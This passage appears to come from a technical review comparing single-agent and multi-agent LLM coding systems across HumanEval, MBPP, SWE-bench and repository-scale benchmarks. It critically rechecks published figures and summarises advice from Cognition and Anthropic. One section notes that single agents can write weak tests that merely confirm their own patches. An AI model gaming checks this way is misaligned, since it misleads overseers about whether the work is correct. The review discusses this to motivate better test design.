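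In a sample of 100 tasks, o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 16.7% on those where its reasoning took five steps or more, and by 2.9% on the rest. The first figure matches one sixth, so it may come from only a few tasks. On short problems, o1-mini sometimes lost to GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues attribute 24% of those losses to needless reasoning.

### A shrinking lead on Gemini 2.0 Flash

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reran several multi-agent systems with Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared the results with the original ones.

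| System and benchmark | Original: one agent | Original: system | Gemini: one agent | Gemini: system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Self-Collaboration, MBPP | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |

The MetaGPT row in Gao and colleagues' table has errors. They give the original gain as 10.7 points, but the difference between 67.0% and 87.7% is 20.7. The 87.7% also appears to be MetaGPT's MBPP score, since its HumanEval score is 85.9%. They label the original results as ChatGPT's, though MetaGPT's came from GPT-4. With the HumanEval score, the original gain is 18.9 points, or 4.7 points over the best GPT-4 baseline that MetaGPT's developers measured. On Gemini, MetaGPT gains 3.0 points over one agent, or about five tasks. The fall from 4.7 points to 3.0 is much smaller than the one in the table.

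Gao and colleagues also compared answers problem by problem. In about 80% of cases, the multi-agent system and the single agent were either both right or both wrong. On HumanEval, this overlap has to be high because both solve most of the tasks. The single agent fails 16 of the 164 tasks and MetaGPT fails 11, so their results can differ on at most 27.

When the researchers moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, the share of problems that both the multi-agent system and the single agent solved rose, while the shares that only one of them solved stayed roughly the same. The system's lead in percentage points is the share that only it solves minus the share that only the single agent solves, so if both shares held steady, the lead did too. The system would then have removed a larger fraction of the single agent's failures, since there were fewer of them. The researchers instead take the results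 as a sign that multi-agent systems lose their advantage.

The token overhead of the extra agents didn't shrink. On HumanEval, the multi-agent systems used 5.1 times as many input tokens as a single agent and 3.5 times as many output tokens. They used 14.8 times as many input tokens on BigCodeBench's hard subset and 220 times as many on a set of competition mathematics problems.

Gao and colleagues trace the weak results to three defects, which they describe using a graph of the system in which agents are nodes and messages are edges.

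A node-level defect occurs when one agent's job is too hard for the model. In a coding pipeline this agent is usually the coder. If the task is easy, a lone model also solves it, and if it is too hard, the analyst and tester can't make up for a coder that can't produce the algorithm. GPT-4o's repeated timeouts on task 129 fit this description.

An edge-level defect occurs when an agent receives more than it can use. In a Self-Collaboration run on a file-name checker, the reviewer asked the coder to consider empty strings, strings of spaces, trailing spaces and double spaces. These unnecessary cases overloaded the coder, which then failed the task. Dong and colleagues had seen the same problem when their tester asked for extra exception handling.

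A path-level defect is a small loss that grows as it passes from agent to agent. In one example, a solver in a mathematics debate reached the correct answer, 55, but the summarising agent reported only that the solvers disagreed. In the next round the same solver, no longer able to see its own derivation, answered 28.

The last two descriptions come from reading individual runs, and Gao and colleagues present them as hypotheses. They don't report how often each defect occurs, so we can't tell from the list which one matters most for code.

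### Points and error reduction

A pipeline that always removes the same share of failures gains fewer points as the direct score rises. Removing 40% of failures adds 12 points at a direct score of 70% but only 2.4 points at 94%. The table shows the points gained and the share of failures removed for pipelines with results on more than one generation of models.

| Pipeline and benchmark | Base model | Direct | Pipeline | Gain in points | Failures removed |
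|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDB, HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | 73.8% | 82.9% | 9.1 | 35% |
| | GPT-4o | 90.4% | 94.5% | 4.1 | 43% |
| | o1-mini | 93.9% | 96.3% | 2.4 | 39% |
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | GPT-4 | 81.2% | 85.9% | 4.7 | 25% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.2% | 93.2% | 3.0 | 31% |
| MapCoder, HumanEval-X | GPT-4o | 78.7% | 84.8% | 6.1 | 29% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.8% | 96.5% | 2.7 | 43% |
| CodeSim, HumanEval-X | GPT-4o | 78.7% | 89.8% | 11.1 | 52% |
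| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.8% | 96.2% | 2.4 | 39% |
| Self-Collaboration, MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 52.2% | 68.2% | 16.0 | 33% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% | 80.8% | 1.2 | 6% |

Every pipeline gains fewer points on the newer model. Measured by the share of failures removed, LDB is steady across three models, MetaGPT and MapCoder improve, and CodeSim declines slightly. Only Self-Collaboration drops sharply, and it is the one pipeline in the table that doesn't run code by default. This pattern supports the idea that running code remains useful as models improve, while having a model judge its own program does not.

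These percentages rest on few tasks, though. When o1-mini fails ten tasks, each one is 10% of the failures, so a pipeline that solves two more or two fewer changes the result by 20 percentage points. The tasks that a strong model still fails are also harder or have faulty wording, so removing 40% of them is more difficult than removing 40% of GPT-3.5's failures.

Zhu and colleagues report far higher rates for AdaCoder, the pipeline that plans only after a failure. It raised GPT-4o from 90.2% to 98.2% on HumanEval and from 67.2% to 91.4% on MBPP, removing 81% and 74% of the failures. But AdaCoder also reached 97.0% on HumanEval with GPT-3.5, solving as many tasks as with GPT-4. CodeSim reached only 89% with ChatGPT, even with extra correct tests. AdaCoder is simpler than CodeSim and is unlikely to do so much better with only the visible examples. A leak from the scoring tests would explain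 the gap. These scores are weak evidence about strong models until someone checks for a leak.

### Is HumanEval simply full?

By 2026, three of the five newer models that Chen, Qi and colleagues tested solved all 164 Python tasks in HumanEval with PerfCodeGen, which allows one repair. No pipeline can improve on that score, so these tasks can no longer measure whether pipelines help the best models.

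The benchmark was too small to reliably separate a pipeline from a direct prompt well before that. A pipeline might, for example, solve four of the ten tasks that o1-mini fails and break none. If the pipeline and the direct prompt were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any task on which they disagree, and a 4–0 result in either direction would occur one time in eight. A pipeline with no losses needs at least six wins to get below the usual 5% threshold. AgentCoder's ten extra tasks with GPT-4o probably meet that standard, but none of the gains on o1-mini do.

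Models already solve most HumanEval problems, which therefore explains much of the decline there. The gains of 14 and 23 points on LiveCodeBench are consistent with this being the whole explanation. But it doesn't explain why Self-Collaboration fixed almost none of the MBPP problems that Gemini 2.0 Flash still failed, which were a fifth of the total. Some MBPP tasks are ambiguous, and agents can't work out the intended meaning by discussing them.

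Arimbur gave Gemini 2.5 Flash MBPP tasks without their tests, and it solved 63.8%. After up to four repairs based on error messages from the scoring tests, it solved 93.8%, the largest gain of any model in the study. Part of that gain probably came from the model learning from the error messages what the tasks required.

### Prompts written for older models

The pipelines' prompts and extraction scripts date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reasoning models often format their replies differently. In Arimbur's runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 73.2% of HumanEval before self-repair, compared with 86.6% for the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because the extraction script mishandled the reasoning in Pro's replies. Self-repair then raised Pro's score by 17.1 points, the largest gain of any model. Readers unaware of the extraction problem could conclude that the strongest reasoning model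 benefits most from self-repair.

Old prompts also help explain why AgentCoder's instructions made o1-mini worse after the loop was removed, and why Qwen3-4B did badly in MapCoder until Lee and colleagues trained it for the roles.

But this explanation fits the newest large models less well. GPT-5.6 Luna followed MapCoder's 2024 prompts well enough to remove 43% of its failures on HumanEval-X. Rigid formats seem to trouble small models and early reasoning models more than current large ones.

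### Reasoning inside the model

Planning prompts ask for reasoning that newer models may already do. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o solved two more HumanEval tasks, while o1-mini solved no more than before. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared a plain prompt with four structured ones, including chain-of-thought and prompts with worked examples, on 218 Python functions from real projects. It tested older and newer versions of three model families. The gains from structured prompts shrank or turned negative from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Worked examples still helped substantially with the move from Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, especially when the prompt also included examples of wrong reasoning. The Mistral results were mixed, but the newer model was also far larger than the older one.

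Rudyk and colleagues tested single prompts, so their results apply to the planning half of a pipeline but not to the half that runs code. The results also suggest that a newer model version doesn't by itself make planning prompts redundant. The Qwen models stayed at 7 billion parameters across versions and still needed examples.

If reasoning inside the model replaces planning, a pipeline should help a reasoning model less as its reasoning effort rises. The existing results are consistent with this. GPT-5-mini at minimal reasoning effort gained 15 points on hard problems from one plan, while o1-mini, which reasons by default, gained nothing from chain-of-thought on easy problems. But these two results don't test the prediction, because they differ in model, benchmark and amount of reasoning.

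A direct test would be to run GPT-5-mini on the same LiveCodeBench problems at several levels of effort, with and without CodeSim, and count the hidden reasoning tokens in both conditions. If a direct prompt with 22,000 reasoning tokens matched CodeSim, the pipeline would be an inefficient way to turn the model's reasoning back on. If CodeSim still led, its advantage would have to come from something reasoning alone can't supply, most likely the results of running the visible tests.

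## From single functions to whole repositories

A function-level benchmark puts everything the model needs into one prompt. A repository contains all of a project's source files, tests and build settings, most of which are irrelevant to any one task. A model working on a repository has to find the relevant code, keep its changes consistent with files it may not have read, and avoid breaking features that already work.

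Most systems for this kind of work let the model choose each step instead of following a fixed order of roles. The developer supplies a scaffold of instructions, tools such as a command line and a file editor, and a loop. In each turn the model chooses a tool call, the scaffold runs it, and the output is added to the conversation. The model might search for a function name, open a file, edit it, run the tests and edit again before it submits. Planning, coding and debugging all happen in one conversation, and the model can run code at any point. A multi-agent system therefore has to beat a much stronger baseline here than the direct prompt used on HumanEval.

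### Twelve Java projects from written requirements

Writing a whole project from a description is the repository task closest to what MetaGPT and ChatDev attempt. Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues (2026) tested this task on 12 Java projects in *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems*. They took the 1,000 most-starred Java repositories created on GitHub in 2025, after GPT-5's training data ended, sorted them into four levels of size and complexity, and drew three at random from each level. GPT-5 wrote a requirements document for each project from its README file and code comments, and the researchers checked that the documents didn't reveal class or method names.

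GPT-5 then built each project in three ways:

- In a single call, the model wrote all the code from the requirements.
- In a sequential pipeline, a planning agent split the requirements into 34 to 54 tasks, invented roles for six to eight agents and assigned the tasks. Each agent wrote code and passed a summary of it to the next one.
- In a pipeline with a review loop, an agent also compared the finished code with the requirements and listed what was missing. The planning agent turned the list into new tasks, for up to ten rounds.

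The table gives averages over five runs. The first three rows cover all 12 projects, and the rest cover the three most complex ones.

| Measure | One call | Sequential pipeline | With review loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes that compile | 31% | 22% | 40% |
| Intended scenarios represented | 61% | 55% | 78% |
| Similarity to the developers' code (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Lines of code, complex projects | 2,237 | 3,064 | 1,140 |
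| Share of the original's length | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Time | 24 min | 1 h 48 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Cost | $0.28 | $1.40 | $1.05 |

None of the three methods reliably produced a working system. A Java build normally stops if any class fails to compile, so a project where 40% of the classes compile doesn't run.

The review loop could not fix this because it never ran the compiler. The reviewing agent only read the code alongside the requirements, so it could notice a missing feature but had no error messages to work from. Missing imports, calls to nonexistent methods and method parameters that differ between files are easy to overlook when reading, but a compiler reports them all at once. Dong and colleagues' simulated tester had the same weakness, though on much shorter programs.

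The summaries that agents passed along probably caused some of these errors. An agent that calls another agent's class needs its exact method names and parameter types. Donato and colleagues concluded that summaries carry information accurately because they named 84% to 91% of the files that each task had changed, but an agent can't learn how to call code from a file name.

The review loop still had the highest compile rate, perhaps because its classes were short and so had less room for errors. On the complex projects they averaged 30 lines, against 49 for the sequential pipeline and 83 for the single call. Both pipelines produced about 16 compiling classes per complex project, and the single call produced about 10. The two pipelines also differed in more than the loop, since Donato and colleagues built the review version on ChatDev 2.0. They suggest that role definitions in a platform's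 prompts explain why the review version sometimes used fewer tokens than the sequential one.

The scenario score is a generous measure. The original projects' tests can't run on code with different class and method names, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, listed the behaviours it found in each version and ChatGPT matched the lists. A match means only that the code appears to address a behaviour, because nobody ran the code to check. The review version matched 72% of the scenarios in the complex projects with 1% as much code as the originals, so many of the matches must be very minimal implementations.

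Donato and colleagues also report that the review loop's advantage grows with project size. Its scenario score was 8 points lower than the single call's on the trivial projects, then 11, 53 and 11 points higher on the simple, moderate and complex ones. With three projects in each group, these results don't show a clear trend.

### SWE-bench and its scaffolds

Researchers can score changes to an existing project with the project's own tests. SWE-bench contains 2,294 issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The system receives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and must produce a patch (a set of edits) that passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that people checked to remove ambiguous descriptions, broken test environments and unsolvable tasks. Django, a web framework, accounts for 46% of the subset. SWE-bench Pro has 731 harder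 tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go.

Chen, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* that 35% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and 41% of those in SWE-bench Pro don't name the faulty files or functions.

A correct patch can also fail the tests. In one matplotlib task, Chen and colleagues' system changed only the code for colours, but a test failed because the test environment had an incomplete copy of pandas, an unrelated library.

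A common baseline is mini-SWE-agent, which *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes as a lightweight agent that explores the repository, writes patches and checks them by running code. Its results depend heavily on the base model. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists mini-SWE-agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified as 9.0% with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 26.0% with gpt-oss-120b, 58.4% with OpenAI's o3 and 74.2% with Gemini 3 Pro.

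Performance also differs among single-agent scaffolds. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, includes a matched comparison of mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands with two model variants. SWE-agent had the highest score in every setting. Its lead over the weakest scaffold was at most 7 points on SWE-bench Lite but reached 21 points on Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, where SWE-agent solved 77.5% of the tasks and mini-SWE-agent solved 56.3%. Differences of that size can therefore arise without dividing work among agents.

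### iCAT-agent: a patch writer and a tester that can't see each other's work

Chen and colleagues built iCAT-agent to address two failures they saw in single-agent runs. An agent may write a weak test that covers only the example in the issue, then write a patch that passes it. Or it may write the patch first, then a test that only confirms what the patch does. Like AgentCoder, iCAT-agent uses separate agents for the code and the tests, but Chen and colleagues adapted this approach to a repository.

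A model call first checks whether the issue names the faulty file and function, describes a fix and gives enough information to reproduce the bug. If any of these is missing, an agent called the Explorer searches the repository. It uses tools that parse the code, so it can retrieve one function or trace which functions call it, and it returns a short summary of suspicious files and lines.

The Validator and the Patch Editor then start at the same time. The Validator writes tests that must fail on the buggy code, because a test that already passes hasn't reproduced the bug. It also selects existing tests that cover related code, to catch patches that break something else. The Patch Editor writes a patch, which the Validator tests in a separate copy of the repository.

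The Patch Editor receives a list of which checks passed and which statements may have contributed to a failure, but not the test code, so it can't write a patch to fit a particular assertion. The Validator receives the patch but not the reasoning behind it. If the same failure keeps coming back, the Validator checks whether its own test is wrong, a step AgentCoder lacks. In one case it found that its test had overwritten a whole group of settings and erased a default value, and it corrected the test.

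Chen and colleagues compared iCAT-agent with other scaffolds running on the same base models.

| Benchmark and base model | Compared with | Baseline | iCAT-agent | Extra issues fixed | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, MiniMax M2.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 75.8% | 79.4% | 18 | 15% |
| Verified, GPT-5-mini | mini-SWE-agent | 56.2% | 64.6% | 42 | 19% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent | 43.7% | 62.2% | 135 | 33% |
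| Pro, GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 67.4% | 62 | 20% |
| Pro, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code | 61.1% | 67.4% | 46 | 16% |

Even the smallest gain, with MiniMax M2.5, is probably not due to chance. iCAT-agent fixed 37 issues that mini-SWE-agent did not, and mini-SWE-agent fixed 19 that iCAT-agent did not. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, the extra cost was one or two cents per issue.

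A Django bug shows how iCAT-agent's design can help. Django failed to recognise the last part of certain URL patterns, and two related functions had the same fault. mini-SWE-agent repaired only one of them. iCAT-agent's Patch Editor eventually repaired both, after the Validator tested the boundary case directly and rejected partial fixes.

The design can also make results worse. In another Django task, the Patch Editor made the correct one-line change and the Validator approved it. The Patch Editor then added an unrelated change that the tests didn't cover, and the final patch failed. mini-SWE-agent submitted the one-line fix and solved the task.

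It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from dividing the work. The baseline scores for SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro appear to come from a public leaderboard, so the conditions may have differed. Single-agent scaffolds can also differ from one another by as much as the largest gain, 18.5 points over SWE-agent. Chen and colleagues didn't test a single agent with iCAT-agent's own tools for reading code and selecting tests.

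Chen and colleagues built their Claude Code baseline with the Claude Code developer kit instead of using the standard product. It has a lead agent with three subagents for exploring, editing and validating, and it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both systems therefore divide the work the same way. The 6-point gap, at $1.49 per issue against $2.67, is evidence that limited messages work better than a lead agent that collects everyone's summaries, but it provides little evidence on whether several agents work better than one.

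It is also unclear how much the Explorer contributes. Chen and colleagues say the improvement is often larger on vaguely described issues, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gain on those issues was 16.5 points, less than the 18.5 overall. They also forced the Explorer to run on 60 well-described issues from each benchmark, 30 of which iCAT-agent had already solved. The number solved fell to 27 on Verified and stayed at 30 on Pro, while costs rose by about a fifth. A second run of the unchanged system would also have failed on some of the 30 and solved some of the others, so only the higher cost is a firm result.

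In Chen and colleagues' system, the Validator's tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the final patch in 75% to 81% of runs. Tao and colleagues used a stricter standard for their separate test writer, whose tests had to pass on the reference repair. A test and a patch that misread the issue in the same way would meet Chen and colleagues' standard.

Changing a scaffold can also affect results without adding agents or tools. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction for a single agent running on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The new wording encouraged the agent to stop and report difficulties, after which a script resumed the conversation and reminded it of the goal. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover, rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, but the agent used more tokens. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of practical command-line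 tasks, scores rose or fell only slightly.

### When removing the scaffold helps

The single-agent scaffold can hinder the model if the task doesn't require a search. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, removed method bodies from a fixed version of Django and asked models to write them again. Without a scaffold, the prompt contained the method's description and the rest of its source file, and the model answered once. With the SWE-agent scaffold, the model received the description and the file's location, and had ten steps to open the file and submit a solution.

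They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, along with SWE-agent-LM, a version of each that its developers trained further on records of agents fixing bugs.

| Base model | No scaffold | Scaffold, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM 7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM 32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

Removing the scaffold raised the scores of three of the four models by 27 to 55 points. The exception was the small trained model, which had adapted so closely to the agent format that it wrapped its plain answers in stray markup the test script couldn't read.

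Much of the loss came from the step limit. With 75 steps, the larger trained model scored 63.5% on the 359 methods inside the scaffold, 11 methods fewer than without it. Also, only the plain prompt included the source file. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that some tasks are better solved without a scaffold. When a method's context fits in one prompt, a scaffold mostly makes the model fetch text that the researcher could have supplied.

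On SWE-bench Verified, where the model has to find the code first, the same training raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 7.0% to 40.2%. A small model's score on repository tasks therefore depends heavily on whether it has learned to use the tools. These experiments cover only older open models and a single agent, so they can't show whether dividing the work among several agents would help stronger models.

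### One agent against several with the same tools

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most controlled comparison of single-agent and multi-agent designs. Every design had the same tools and task prompts, and a team had the same limit on total steps as a single agent. The study tested 260 combinations of base model, design and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

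Two of the six benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, involve software. The table shows the average score on SWE-bench Verified across eight models, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Design | How the agents work together | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 52.2% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent delegates, and the others can also exchange messages | 51.1% |
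| Centralised | A lead agent delegates and combines the results | 50.6% |
| Decentralised | All agents discuss with one another | 49.4% |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them | 44.4% |

No team beat the single agent, but Kim and colleagues used only 20 SWE-bench tasks for each combination, or 160 attempts per design. The hybrid, centralised and decentralised teams trailed by the equivalent of two to five attempts, which is well within chance. Only the independent design's deficit, about 12 attempts, stands out. That design joins several patches without checking them, which is a poor way to fix a bug.

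On Terminal-Bench, a single agent averaged 34.4%, independent agents 35.0% and the centralised team 27.8%. Results on the other benchmarks varied far more. On financial analysis, where agents could research different sources at the same time, a centralised team improved on the single agent by 81% in relative terms. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent, because agents researched recipes and checked inventories that a single agent could look up in one step.

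Kim and colleagues argue that extra agents stop paying off once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In it, adding agents has an effect of its own (0.040) and an effect that shrinks as the single agent's score rises (−0.236). The two cancel when the single agent's score is

$$P^* = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.17$$

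standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to about 45%. But the estimate of 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Over that range, holding the other number fixed, the threshold moves from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The data support the general idea that strong single agents leave less to gain, but not a specific cutoff.

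Terminal-Bench doesn't fit the rule well either. Its single-agent average is below 45%, yet the largest reported gain from using a team was about one more success in 160 attempts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark having only two tools, which leaves a lead agent little to coordinate.

They also report that the regression picks the best design for 87% of held-out combinations. It explains 37% of the variation in held-out scores, but a simpler version that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. Measures of how agents communicate therefore add very little to the prediction.

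iCAT-agent gained on SWE-bench Verified with base models that already solved 56% and 76% of the issues, well above Kim and colleagues' threshold. The two studies tested different things. Kim and colleagues compared ways for agents to communicate and left specialised roles out of the comparison, so none of their teams had a tester that wrote its tests without seeing the reasoning behind the patch. Their teams also had to share a fixed number of steps, while iCAT-agent brought its own tools. The controlled study is better evidence that extra agents don't help by themselves, and the iCAT-agent results suggest that a separate tester might.

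### How many agents for a web application?

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) directly tested the effect of the number of agents. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, which argues that adding people to a project can slow it down. The researchers had the model Kimi K2 build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system, with between one and 32 agents. The roles were always product manager, architect, engineer and project manager.

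As teams grew, tokens per agent fell at first, reached a minimum at about eight agents for most of the applications, and then rose again. Wu and colleagues call this minimum the optimal number of agents, but the total number of tokens, and therefore the cost, rose with every increase in team size. If one agent used 10,000 tokens and eight used 40,000, the average per agent would halve while the total quadrupled. They report no quality scores for these runs, so it is unclear whether the larger teams built better applications.

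They then propose a team with a coordinator, modelled on Brooks's comparison of a programming team to a surgical team. Eight agents that all talk to each other have 28 links between them, while eight that report only to a coordinator have eight. They compare this design with MetaGPT and Claude Code on five web applications, using the same small-context Moonshot model for all three.

| Comparison | Required features working | Tokens | Time |
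|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 s |
| Coordinated team, same comparison | 84% | 7,637 | 136 s |
| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 160 s |
| Coordinated team, same comparison | 85.7% | 7,437 | 215 s |

The 3.7-point lead over Claude Code is too small to mean much. The coordinated team ran in both comparisons, and its score for the equipment-borrowing application was 78% in one and 100% in the other, a 22-point difference between runs.

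The MetaGPT result is even harder to use. MetaGPT used 1,896 tokens per application, prompts included, across 15 model calls, or about 126 tokens per call. That total is a small fraction of what MetaGPT's developers reported for a small application, so this version probably wasn't passing full documents between its roles. The Claude Code figures also contain an error, since they list one application with 1,070 lines of working code but only 1,174 tokens, about one token per line. The study gives no reliable evidence that a larger team of agents builds better software.

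### What Cognition and Anthropic advise

Companies that sell coding agents have revised their advice on this question as models have improved. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that works on software tasks with little supervision. In June 2025, its co-founder Walden Yan argued against multi-agent systems in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, giving two principles: agents should share their context, and every action carries implicit decisions. If two agents write parts of one program at the same time, they may choose different styles or handle an edge case differently, and the parts then conflict.

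Anthropic took a similar position the next day. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends out several others to search in parallel. Anthropic reported good results for research, but noted that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents in its own product, Devin. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still rejects groups of agents that write code in parallel without a clear structure, but recommends designs in which one agent writes and others advise. In one such design, a reviewing agent reads the finished changes without seeing the coding agent's conversation. Yan reports that it finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, 58% of them severe. He thinks the review works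 best without shared context, partly because a short context leaves the model more attention for the code. The figures are Cognition's own, and Yan doesn't report how many bugs Devin would find by reviewing its work in the same conversation.

Yan also describes a failed attempt to pair models of different strength. Cognition's small, fast model SWE-1.5 could call Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help, but it was poor at choosing when to call and what to request. Pairing Claude and GPT models of similar strength worked better, because each could handle the tasks it did best.

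*Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic therefore recommends dividing work by the context each part requires, not by type as MetaGPT and ChatDev do. For example, an agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows the code.

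That advice conflicts with iCAT-agent, whose tester benefits from not knowing how the patch was written. But Anthropic makes an exception for checking, where a separate verifier can work well because it needs only the finished program and the success criteria. The verifier's main failure is declaring the work finished after one or two tests, so Anthropic suggests telling it to run the whole test suite.

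Both companies now let agents work in parallel on separate pieces. Cognition's *Devin can now manage Devins* suggests splitting a large refactoring into independent batches, with a separate agent for each. Yan adds that the managing agents tended to give overly detailed instructions and to act as if the agents under them had the same context, and that Cognition had to correct both problems.

The most ambitious public example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in model costs. According to course slides from UT Austin, each agent worked in its own container, a sealed-off copy of the system. It claimed a task by adding a file to a shared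 repository and later merged its changes with the other agents' work.

Carlini's project suits parallel work unusually well. Many of its tasks are separate C files that fail to compile, and the agents could compare their compiler with GCC, an established compiler, to locate the faults. Yan points out that such demonstrations have simple success criteria that a program can check, which most real software lacks. The project also had no single-agent run with the same budget, so its success shows that a team can finish a task of this size but not that a team was the better choice.
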